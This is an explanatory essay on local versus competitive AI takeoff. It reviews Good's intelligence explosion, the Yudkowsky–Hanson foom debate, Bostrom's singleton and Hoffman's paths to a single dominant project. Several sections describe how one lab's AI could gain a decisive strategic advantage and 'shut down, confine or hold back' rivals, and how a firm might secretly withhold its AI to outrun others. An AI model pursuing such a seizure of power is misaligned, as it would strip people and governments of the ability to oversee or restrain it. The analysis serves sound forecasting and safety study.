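# Local and competitive fast takeoff, and the effect of raising human and artificial intelligence together

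## What do "local" and "competitive" takeoff mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. People who expect one disagree about how long it would last and who would take part. In a local takeoff, one project gains most of the new capability, mainly through its own work. In a competitive takeoff, several rival projects advance together, each gaining much from the others. A project can be a company, a government laboratory or an alliance of either. The difference matters in part because it affects whether anyone would be strong enough to restrain a project that went wrong.

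Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012). In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described a mechanism by which this could happen. His best-known account of it is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly,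 Althaus and Skipper, includes a condition that quotations often omit, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Good's guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up well, but his timing has not. He thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, according to a passage quoted on organism.earth.

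### The feedback loop

An intelligence explosion now means a rapid rise in machine capability caused by AI systems doing more and more of the work of improving AI. A team trains an AI that is about as good at AI research as its own staff, then sets many copies of it to work on the next system. The copies might find a more efficient way to train, which the team uses to build a successor that is a better researcher. The team then puts the successor to the same work. What happens next depends on how much each round adds and how long a round takes (the generation time).

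In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the loop using the first nuclear reactor, and his figures show why both quantities matter. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The output grew that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast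 for the same gain per round.

Yudkowsky uses the number to sort opinions about AI, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium does not think. Someone who puts it below one expects progress to die out because each discovery makes the next harder to find. Even an artificial John von Neumann would do less interesting work than the original, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Someone who puts it slightly above one expects AI to feed gradually into the world economy and speed up its growth, with no single system contributing much. Someone who puts it far above one, with short rounds, expects a system that can improve itself by rewriting its software or buying more hardware, without waiting for a new chip factory.

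Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want laboratories to measure this loop by tracking internally, in a standard way, how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, they call this speedup the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

### Three separate questions

Good did not say where the loop would run. It could run inside one building, or across the whole world, with one firm's AI improving a chip, another's improving a training method, and everyone buying both. People often treat where the loop runs as part of the question of how fast takeoff would be or who would end up in charge, which causes much confusion.

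Even the speed of a takeoff has no single definition. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect: minutes to days in a fast takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and decades or centuries in a slow one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. An online catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, lists both definitions among a dozen others, and the two are not equivalent. Even Christiano's slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

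"Local" and "competitive" describe how many projects take part at the front. Some writers say "global" or "distributed" instead of "competitive", and others speak of "individual" and "collective" takeoffs. A project's lead is how far ahead it is, measured in time (the nearest rival is eight months behind) or as a ratio of capability (its systems do three times as much research as the rival's on the same chips). Diffusion is the spread of methods and capabilities from the leader to other projects through sale, publication, copying, staff moves or theft.

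Yudkowsky sketched the two extremes. At the local end there are few projects, they publish little, and their AIs differ so much in design that none can use another's improvements. The first project to set off the loop does it with an algorithm nobody else has. At the global end many projects run AIs similar enough to trade code. Most of what improves any one AI comes from outside it, and an innovation earns more on the market than as a secret. Nobody can solve 90 percent of a hard problem before somebody else has solved 88 percent of it. Yudkowsky notes that these features need not go together, since projects might be both numerous and secretive, for example. A shared rise also need not be hostile. A commenter on *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* would reserve "collective" for systems that advance without competing in the short run, and "multipolar" for systems in active competition.

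Takeoff outcomes also differ in how many agents hold power afterwards. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, with several independent powers at the top.

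Yudkowsky's local extreme ends in a singleton, but a singleton can also arise without a local takeoff. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, which companies or countries that had risen side by side could reach by treaty, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because those who keep it favour others who keep it. A project could also come out of a takeoff well ahead and still share the world with governments it cannot overrule, if its lead falls short of what Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to permit complete world domination.

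### Four imagined takeoffs

Leave power aside for a moment and combine the other two questions, letting "fast" mean months and "slow" mean decades.

A fast and local takeoff might go like this. In March a company finds that its newest AI matches its best researchers. It tells nobody and moves most of its chips from paying customers to internal research. In May the AI finds a training method that no outsider has thought of. By September the company's systems do in an afternoon what takes a rival laboratory a month, and its rivals know only that it has stopped publishing.

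Now suppose five companies in three countries reach the March stage within weeks of each other. Their AIs find improvements every day, but engineers change jobs, customers study the products and spies copy files, so most discoveries reach the other four companies within two weeks. Ten months later, all five have systems far beyond any human scientist. The lead has changed four times, and no company has pulled away. The economist Robin Hanson, the best-known critic of the local picture, expects roughly this type of future, though through a different technology. Yudkowsky cites his forecast of a world economy with a doubling time between a month and a year.

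A takeoff that is both slow and local is an odd combination, but it is possible. Suppose one consortium owns the only factories that can make a necessary kind of chip. Anyone can read its papers, but no one else can build the hardware. The consortium starts level with its rivals, and the ratio between its best system and the next best grows by 10% each year. Few people notice the change in any given year, but after thirty years the ratio is about seventeen to one.

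A slow and competitive takeoff would look more like the spread of electricity. Dozens of firms assemble AI from standard parts, buy from one another and hire one another's staff. Each improvement is small and costs more than the last. Machines take over research one field at a time over forty years, and no single decade clearly marks the takeoff.

Speed and locality are separate but related. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed, in response to an audience member at a live debate in 2011, that faster improvement makes a local takeoff more likely if all other speeds are held constant. The transcript appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If ideas also leak faster, as they do among the five companies above, the conclusion no longer follows.

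### Raising human intelligence in the same years

In all four sketches the people stay as they are. They might not. Intelligence amplification, "amplification" for short, means raising the thinking ability of people, and its kinds differ a good deal:

- Biological change works on the brain itself, through drugs, gene editing or the selection of embryos.
- Brain interfaces connect neurons to computers, so that a person could draw on a machine without going through eyes and fingers.
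- Whole brain emulation means running a detailed model of a particular human brain on a computer, where it might run faster than the original and in many copies.
- Tools help from outside the head, as writing does and as software does now.

Emulation does not fit neatly in this list because an emulated person is also software, and cheaper computing would increase the number of emulated people just as it increases the number of AIs.

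Amplification has been part of the subject for decades. In *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed intimate computer interfaces and biological improvement among the routes to greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected within thirty years. According to Yudkowsky, Vinge first ran into the problem while trying to write a story about a man who raises his own intelligence with a brain interface. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. Yudkowsky also accepted that people with brain interfaces could create an intelligence explosion by designing the next generation of interfaces, but he expected the fastest explosion to come from an AI that rewrites its own code.

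Amplification matters to takeoff because people build the AI, work out how to copy it at rival projects, and decide in government what to allow. Arguments about local and competitive takeoff mostly assume that these people's abilities stay fixed. Yudkowsky makes this assumption explicit. He expects biological humans to fall behind even in a takeoff that many AI projects share, because nobody can load a newly discovered way of thinking into a brain that has no ports. Amplification would weaken that assumption, and how much would depend on how strong it is and who gets it. In 2008 Yudkowsky found it believable that a series of drugs worth five IQ points each would bring the economy's doubling time to about seven years. That would be a large change by ordinary standards, but small compared with a fall to Hanson's doubling time of a month to a year. Amplification could begin inside a single company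 or reach whole populations at about the same time.

### Where the dispute comes from

The argument over locality took its present shape in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky and Hanson, who taught at George Mason University, were both writing. Hanson described an imaginary firm, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's work on intelligence amplification. Engelbart had proposed in 1962 to augment human intellect with computers, and he led a team that used its own software to build better software. The team first showed the public a computer mouse in 1968. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should be a more credible UberTool than Engelbart's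 group had been.

The exchange ran into December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and "foom" became the nickname for the sudden local version. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about less than the number of posts suggests. Both expected machines to eventually do much of the world's thinking, and both accepted that growth could become very fast. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it under 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it over 10 percent. A disagreement over terms also helped clarify the subject. Hanson had listed the conditions under which one competitor beats the rest by a wide margin, and called them "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected that the title should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff", because an AI more powerful than all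 others might still be kind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky described the local scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. Hanson granted that world growth might speed up enormously and said the issue was "how local will it be?" The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people were for it and 40 against; afterwards, 32 were for and 33 against, and the rest had become undecided. Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. The result is hard to interpret in any case, because the motion combined the question of how far ahead the first project gets with the question of how much it then controls.

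Yudkowsky's 2013 report was partly an attempt to get beyond competing comparisons with farming, industry and the evolution of the brain. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in for how much additional thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself, and then state which historical facts would count against that curve. He presented this as an open problem.

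## Why might one project leave the others behind?

Yudkowsky's 2013 report starts with a puzzle about economic growth. Economists who expect technology to bring very fast growth usually assume that the more a society knows, the faster it learns. If so, the country that knows most should pull further ahead every year. Yet when Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year, while Australia, a much richer country per head, was growing at about 3 percent.

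Yudkowsky's answer is that knowledge spreads between countries. China could grow quickly because it was cheaply importing what other countries had already worked out. He contrasts this with the ancestors of modern humans, who moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because a helpful mutation in one line could not get into the other. Viruses can in theory carry a gene between species, but as far as anyone knows, almost no genes passed between hominids and chimpanzees. If hominid genes had kept spreading to other primates, Yudkowsky argues, hominids would not have pulled far ahead, however strongly each improvement in their brains helped to bring about the next.

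The comparison shows that compounding does not by itself produce a runaway leader, so the first project will not necessarily win just because AI improves AI. The absence of a runaway country does not rule out a runaway project either, because improvements spread between countries but mostly not between species. The outcome depends on how fast improvements reach the followers compared with how fast the leader makes new ones. The peoples of the Americas were an intermediate case. They had almost no contact with Eurasia, and by 1492 they were far behind Europe in ships, steel and guns.

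The comparison between chimpanzees and hominids is only an illustration, and it does not establish which kind of border runs between two AI laboratories. Chimpanzees were not trying to catch up. They could not study a hominid brain, hire a hominid, or conclude from the hominids' success that a better brain was worth having. A rival laboratory can do the equivalent of all three.

Yudkowsky also uses the apes to argue that gains in intelligence did not get much harder for evolution as brains improved. If they had, other species should have had time to nearly catch up, as happened with poisons, where millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. He admits that evolution probably selected harder on brains once hominids began doing more with them, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees need not mean that improvement got easier as brains got better. In *AlphaGo Zero and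 the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls Hanson replying that the human advantage looked like a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate culture. If Hanson is right, humans got ahead because they had started to share what they learned, and the local side's favourite example is partly an example of diffusion.

### Designs that cannot trade

One of Yudkowsky's six main conditions for an extremely local takeoff is that AI designs are incompatible. He had already defended this idea at length in 2008. In a post included in his debate volume with Hanson, he imagined two AIs running the same source code. Each sees an apple for the first time, forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language", and they would need a special language to exchange what they have learned. Exchanging it would be far harder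 if their source code differed. In 2008, someone writing a new AI program might download a database of examples, but nobody bought ready-made learned content to plug in.

He thought improvements to an AI's code would stay within the project that made them for the same reason, because an AI can rewrite itself more easily than it can sell the rewrite to an AI with a different design. He also argued that a takeoff would begin before AIs got good enough at trading to change this. To adapt an improvement from a different design, an AI would have to understand AI theory, and an AI that understands AI theory can improve itself.

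This condition has held up worst. The field settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores both men's predictions against AI systems up to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, gives Hanson a clear win here. Hanson had expected AI designs to converge, because most technologies start with many designs and then settle on ones that later look obvious. An improvement to the transformer now helps with speech, text and images, whoever finds it. Yudkowsky's argument about AI theory also left out that human engineers can transfer improvements from one system to another without the systems needing to understand them.

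Yudkowsky's claim about learned content has held up better. Two commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* supported it. One said that two language models can hardly exchange knowledge except when a developer trains one on the other's output, and the other said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* itself gives evidence against the claim, pointing to networks that developers reuse as parts of other systems and to image generators that users can merge by averaging their internal numbers. The merging works when the generators share a design and training data, and Yudkowsky had allowed an exception for closely related AIs whose makers wanted them to share.

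On balance, training methods spread between laboratories, while the leaders mostly keep their trained models to themselves. A follower that knows the method must still pay to train its own model, which protects the leader only against followers that are short of chips or money.

### Few projects behind closed doors

A local takeoff also requires a small number of leading projects that publish little. Yudkowsky said projects might keep their work secret for profit, as hedge funds do, or because they fear what people would do with it, which is why the physicist Leo Szilard delayed telling the world about nuclear chain reactions.

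For years, Google and others published their main results, and secrecy seemed unlikely to put one project ahead. That now seems more plausible. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, and leading laboratories now commonly withhold such details. However, Yudkowsky imagined a project that kept its AI to itself, while today's laboratories sell access to almost anyone. One commenter on the scoring counted this as an obvious advantage for Hanson. Customers cannot work out the whole method from the product, but a rival who buys access learns what is possible and can train its own models on the answers.

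There are few leading projects, as the local picture requires, but for a reason Yudkowsky did not expect. He thought the scarce ingredient was insight. In 2006 his own institute was seeking money to build a self-improving AI, and in the debate he estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. But a leading project also turned out to need an enormous number of chips, which few can get. People usually date the deep learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image recogniser written to run on graphics chips. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing used in machine-learning runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

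If AI needs a lot of computing power, newcomers are kept out, which makes a local takeoff more likely by helping whoever is already ahead. But the same need makes a sudden takeoff harder and rules out one by a small project in a basement. To multiply its intelligence by adding hardware, an AI that already needs a warehouse full of chips would have to buy, rent or steal more of them, which takes time and which outsiders may notice.

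When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for people who expected progress from sheer scale. He still doubted that anyone could match a human just by scaling the design up to 300 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and ten trillion training samples. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with transformers, but they have also added new kinds of training, so this does not cleanly test his doubt. His broader belief in algorithms has not failed either. A commenter on the scoring noticed that some newer models seemed to match predecessors ten times their size, using about a tenth of the training computation. But the idea that good algorithms could do without large amounts of hardware has failed.

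### A step that nobody else has

One project is more likely to set off the loop with its own algorithm if progress comes in large steps rather than small ones. During the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that AI was about ten insights away from human level, and at one point that it might be only one or two important ones. Hanson expected thousands of small insights from a large community, with a few big ones among them. In a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson wrote that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research.

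Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017, was an example of a large lump. It learned by playing against itself for three days, without any human games. It used one neural network where its predecessor had used two, ran on four of Google's own chips, and was stronger than every earlier version. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that no professional could seriously challenge them. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, a single laboratory should have needed parts from a whole market of specialist suppliers to do this.

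He wrote that others could not simply build their own AlphaGo Zero because Google had chips that it did not sell, or DeepMind had people who knew how to make existing ideas work, or both. Neither explanation involves a secret algorithm. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to advance quickly, and that a Go program is very narrow.

The broad systems that came later support Hanson's view that progress comes mostly in small steps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred little ways, and the best-known large step of the period, the transformer, became available to everyone at once. Language models also learn from a large share of what people have written, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.

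Yudkowsky did better on generality. In 2008 he argued that an AI able to do biology research would need a whole mind and could therefore learn many other jobs, just as no economy can make only toasters. A single model can now write software, discuss law and help with biology. This somewhat favours a local takeoff, because a laboratory with a general model can do much of its research without waiting for specialist suppliers.

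### A mind that grows in one piece

Yudkowsky also required that the leading AI be able to spread onto more and more hardware while still acting as one agent with coherent goals. He considers it anthropomorphic to worry that a very large mind would run short of internal communication and break into parts with their own aims. People quarrel because they evolved separate interests, whereas the neurons in a brain or the ants in a colony share a genetic future and mostly cooperate.

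Developers now train a single network across many thousands of chips, so the part about hardware has held up. They then run the network as many copies, each with its own task, which usually communicate in words. The copies have the same training and probably similar leanings, but it is still unclear whether a hundred thousand of them would act as one agent for months.

Locality depends less on unity among a project's AIs than Yudkowsky's list suggests. A project whose AIs have conflicting goals could still leave its rivals behind, as a company with feuding departments sometimes does. Unity matters more for what the project could do with its lead.

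### How seven days could become a gulf

Yudkowsky's remaining condition is a spike in capability late in the process. Suppose the nearest competitor is seven days behind, a gap that hardly matters in ordinary research, when the leading AI reaches superintelligence or learns to predict protein structures well enough to begin building molecular machines. Within those seven days, it becomes capable enough to shut down, confine or hold back any competitor it chooses.

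A competitor may follow exactly the same path and stay only seven days behind, yet the gap in capability widens as growth speeds up. A seven-day lead makes a project about 1.3 percent more capable than its rival if capability doubles once a year, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every day.

One of his landmarks has partly been reached. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the structures of most single proteins well. DeepMind released the results for free, and no large gap opened between laboratories. This is a weak test, because predicting the shapes of natural proteins is far short of designing molecular machinery.

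Yudkowsky considers very high returns on reinvested thought the only factor that is almost enough by itself to let one project leave the others behind. He allows one exception, in case large minds really must split into quarrelling parts. In an example he calls too extreme for even him to believe, a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds after the discovery. No other project will happen to find the trick in those five seconds, however many projects there are and however similar their designs. The finder would not sell the trick either, because even a billion dollars, paid within one second, is worth less than keeping quiet for the other four.

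The logic holds, but it depends on whether a project can exploit a discovery faster than its rivals can make the same discovery. A seven-day lead is ample if exploiting the discovery takes five seconds, but nearly worthless if it takes two years. Today, hardware and experiments determine how long this takes. If a better algorithm becomes useful only after a training run of several months, or only with chips that nobody has made yet, the leader's capabilities rise more gradually and rivals catch up while they are still rising.

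Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he leaned towards a local takeoff mostly because he expected such high returns, and less because AI designs were so diverse. The failure of the argument about incompatible designs therefore weakens his case less than it first appears to. He had already become less sure of that argument because open-source chess programs had improved faster when their developers shared algorithms. Together with Hanson's argument about convergence, this had "shifted" him "significantly" towards taking a shared rise seriously, though he called it only "not completely unthinkable". He also accepted that the two outcomes might be so closely balanced that policy could decide between them, for example by giving a well-intentioned project enough money, computers and good researchers to stay in front.

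High returns are the hardest of his conditions to judge, because a spike in returns might not appear until late, but he did name some earlier signs. In the 2008 posts he described a mind that does many tasks well, already uses huge amounts of hardware and cannot improve itself, so its programmers push it smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said that it would count against him to some degree. This fairly describes how language models developed. He ruled out more firmly that such a mind could keep improving smoothly to the level of a very smart person, and somewhat beyond, without an intelligence explosion. AI is only now entering that range.

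### One project against everyone else's research

A local takeoff requires a single project to out-research the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argues that this is less demanding than it sounds, because the world does research very inefficiently.

He began with a naive estimate of humanity's computing power. Seven billion people, with a hundred billion neurons each, a thousand connections per neuron and a hundred signals a second, come to about 10^26 operations per second. He then deducted what doesn't go into AI research. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists work on something other than AI. Researchers also sleep, spend years in school relearning what others already know, and explain their ideas in speech, which loses most of what they were thinking. After these deductions, he suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity actually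 applies to AI.

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played a "World Team" over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part, about five thousand voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars advised them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never worked so hard on a game. By Yudkowsky's count, one brain with about 10^14 connections between neurons had beaten a group with about 10^18. The team played far better than its individual members, but none of them could work out part of a position and then copy that state of mind into a hundred others, as AIs might.

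Yudkowsky later added the correction that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts. Yudkowsky accepted that this weakened the evidence substantially. Kasparov also sometimes took advice from two other strong players, so the team was not quite playing against one brain. Later computer analysis showed that the position after the fiftieth move was still a draw, and that the team lost it with a mistake on its fifty-fourth. The game is therefore rather weak evidence against large groups, since Kasparov could read the team's plans and still barely won.

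The larger claim does not depend on the chess game. Yudkowsky thought that science had gained little from the vast growth in the number of scientists, since he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Whether AIs would do better depends on the reason. If problems get harder as fields advance, or each discovery has to wait for the one before it, AIs would run into the same limits. If the cause is bureaucracy and ageing professors who will not change their minds, a single AI spreading onto more hardware might escape it. Yudkowsky preferred the second explanation, but said that the sociology of science was not really his field.

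His point about copying has held up very well. A laboratory trains a model once and then runs as many copies as its chips allow, without training each one separately. His guess that a moderately funded project could afford enough computing has held up badly. Even if chips were cheap, the argument would have a gap, because it compares one project's AI with human researchers. If three rivals have AI researchers that are nearly as good and also work around the clock, the leader must outdo those too.

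Yudkowsky knew of this objection. He says Hanson would take any argument that assumed one AI was ahead and ask how it would go with many AIs of about equal ability. Yudkowsky found this exercise less useful because he expected one AI to get ahead, but that is the point in dispute. The inefficiency of human research is a good reason to expect machines to overtake people, but it doesn't explain why one laboratory's machines would overtake another's.

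## Why might many projects rise together?

One laboratory's machines can leave another's behind only if they have a source of progress that the other lacks. Robin Hanson doubts that such a source would last long. Every project buys from other firms, learns from them and sells to them, so the economy that helps the leader also helps its rivals.

In the posts that open Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate volume, Hanson describes the economy as a web of tools that people use to improve other tools. Some of these improvements form loops. For example, better machine tools help a steelworks make better steel, which in turn makes better machine tools. When a loop is short and each step helps a lot, all the tools in it can improve very quickly, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually end soon, and he counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth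 rate of the world economy.

Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool plans to start such a storm in private. But a firm that hoards an improvement gives up the income from selling it. Suppose a firm with 1,000 researchers finds a method that makes research 10 percent more productive. If it keeps the method secret, it gains the equivalent of 100 extra researchers. If it sells the method to other firms, which employ 50,000 researchers in total and pay half of what the method is worth to them, it earns enough to hire 2,500 researchers. Yudkowsky sets out this view in his 2013 report and compares the seller to Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other books with the money.

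The seller in this example still does better than any of its customers. Its financial lead grows, and it could become rich enough to buy more chips than its rivals. But its customers now have the method too, so its lead in knowledge shrinks.

### Engelbart's team

Douglas Engelbart's group, which Hanson considered the closest real case to UberTool, had a very strong start. Its 1968 demonstration included the mouse and working video conferencing, email and hypertext. But as Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams* (2008), Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Hanson argued that such tools depend on the same slow build-up of small insights that he expected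 in AI.

Yudkowsky agreed that the team could not have pulled far ahead, but he blamed the kind of tool it was building. Engelbart's software helped with typing and editing, while most of the effort of writing goes into finding good arguments and sentences. If Engelbart overestimated the effort writers spent struggling with typewriters by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20 percent shrinks to 2 percent. The team also depended on outsiders for nearly everything. When a project makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent.

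A chain of improvements would not have helped the team enough either. Yudkowsky imagines a 50 percent gain that leads to a further 10 percent and then another 1 percent. Together these make the team about 1.7 times as productive. The outside world has a thousand times as many brains, so a firm in that position has no hope of competing alone and may as well sell its tools.

He expected a different result if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the work outsiders do. By the same arithmetic, a project that produced 60 percent of the progress it used would speed up by 60 percent if it doubled its productivity. Today's AI laboratories are in between. They develop many of their own training methods, and their AIs do part of the work, but most still buy chips and electricity from other companies, as Engelbart would have had to.

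One case can't settle much, but Engelbart's team counts for more than a firm picked at random, because Hanson chose the team that came closest to UberTool's plan. However, the team never tried the secretive part of that plan. It showed its work publicly, and Engelbart was not trying to get ahead of everyone. It also ran out of money, so nobody knows how far it would have got with better funding. The case is decent evidence that better tools do not let a small human team get ahead of the rest of the world, but weak evidence about tools that do the thinking. Hanson also can't recall any small team that gained sudden power by improving its own tools, which is suggestive, though he was relying on memory rather than a systematic search.

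### What widens and narrows a gap

Hanson accepted that some innovations had very unequal results. For example, our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, and he thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, with some help from shared standards. He listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor beats the others in a race to design a product, such as a lawnmower or a phone.

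Gaps between competitors widen when they start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Gaps narrow when firms need parts from each other and when information leaks. Shared standards make leaks more useful, since a rival can more easily use a stolen or published idea if its own product works in a similar way. With more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but beats the average by more. A handful of AI projects could therefore stay close together at the front while hundreds of others fall far behind.

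Rivals can also limit their losses by owning parts of each other. Hanson's example is the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers trying to profit from the First World War. A banker whose country is threatened can fight or buy control of the country that threatens it. AI projects with large stakes in each other would lose less if one of them won, and would have more reason to share information.

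### Architecture and content

Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson suspected that the whole dispute was about how much architecture matters. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its small modular ones. Suppose that AIs share a common architecture, improve mainly by accumulating content, and accumulate it faster the more they already have. The AI industry as a whole might then grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead. A project would need a long run of powerful architectural insights to do that. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough.

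In another post, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers of language models train a fairly simple kind of network on huge amounts of text, and it works far better than he thought possible. But in the comments under the same post, he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of the content that humans have built up. He was right that AI would depend heavily on such content. Language models inherit it through the text they train on, and much of that text is available to any project that can afford to process it.

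### What a fully shared rise would look like

In the "extremely global takeoff" that Yudkowsky described in 2013, many projects run similar AIs and sell each other their improvements. His list has several further features:

- Successful techniques replace the present variety of designs.
- The world economy of AIs gets high returns as a whole, but no single part of it can take off alone.
- Very large AIs split into parts with goals of their own.
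- Projects that fall behind get higher returns, because they can cheaply import what the leaders know, and the leaders do not destroy or absorb them.
- Even technologies such as molecular manufacturing appear gradually and in many places at once, so leads stay small.
- The process ends with a lot of trade and no global coordination, which Yudkowsky warns is not necessarily good.

A competitive takeoff does not need all of these features. Five AIs that each acted as a single agent could still rise together, and so could five companies in an industry that a sixth could not afford to enter. The number of projects at the front may be small. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff, describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly. Trade and the ability to catch up matter most, because without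 them even a thousand projects would diverge in capability.

### Four ways to lose a lead

*Paths to singleton* (Hoffman, 2016) first describes a world in which rivals can keep up with the leader because developers license their algorithms as soon as they have something to sell. Anyone with enough money can then buy access to the most advanced algorithms, so it hardly matters which project made a discovery. Rivals can no longer keep up this way if returns on investment accelerate so quickly that one owner acquires most of the world's resources before anyone else can adjust, or if developers find that they gain more by keeping their algorithms to themselves.

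A project that keeps its algorithms secret might still earn the most by renting out its AI. A wealthy rival could then hire the best AI available to help build its own. AI companies already sell access to their models. The leading project can end this arrangement by taking its AI off the market and using it only to improve itself, which Hoffman describes as switching from maximising wealth to maximising intelligence.

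Suppose a project uses 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for research. By cutting off its customers, it could increase its research computing by a factor of 2.5 almost immediately, and its rivals could no longer use its AI. But it would also lose its customers' money, and rivals with similar AIs could do the same once they noticed. The project would need large reserves or very patient investors to last until the extra research produced returns. It could also take a smaller step by keeping its newest AI to itself and renting out an older one, which would bring in less money but also help rivals less.

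Leaks can help followers catch up even if the leader sells nothing. The leader has to explore many ideas without knowing which will work, while followers can concentrate on the ones that did. They may therefore advance faster than the leader without seeing its code. Leaks will not close the gap if followers know the method but lack the chips or private data to use it, or if the leader makes discoveries faster than others can copy them. Automating research could also stop one kind of leak, because an AI that does research cannot take a job with a competitor, although a spy might steal a copy of it.

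Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit researchers. Hoffman points out that the best researchers like to work with each other on the most advanced projects, so a leader can attract more of them and extend its lead. A completely secret project would lose this advantage because outside researchers wouldn't know about it. Recruiting them matters less once AIs do most of the research.

Diminishing returns could slow the leading AI project while its followers catch up. At any given time, there may be a point beyond which making an AI smarter costs more than it earns. Hoffman compares this to hiring a specialist to save half a cent per transaction, which would hardly pay off for one restaurant but easily would for a chain with thousands of locations. Similarly, a leading AI project might have little reason to go further until its market grows, while projects behind it profit by catching up.

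This would no longer hold if improving intelligence stayed more profitable than every other investment, and the leading projects either could not borrow or had become large compared with all the capital available. The best way to make money would then also be the best way to gain intelligence, so each project would reinvest everything it earned in its AI. Hoffman concludes that if returns also increased with intelligence, nobody could overtake the leader.

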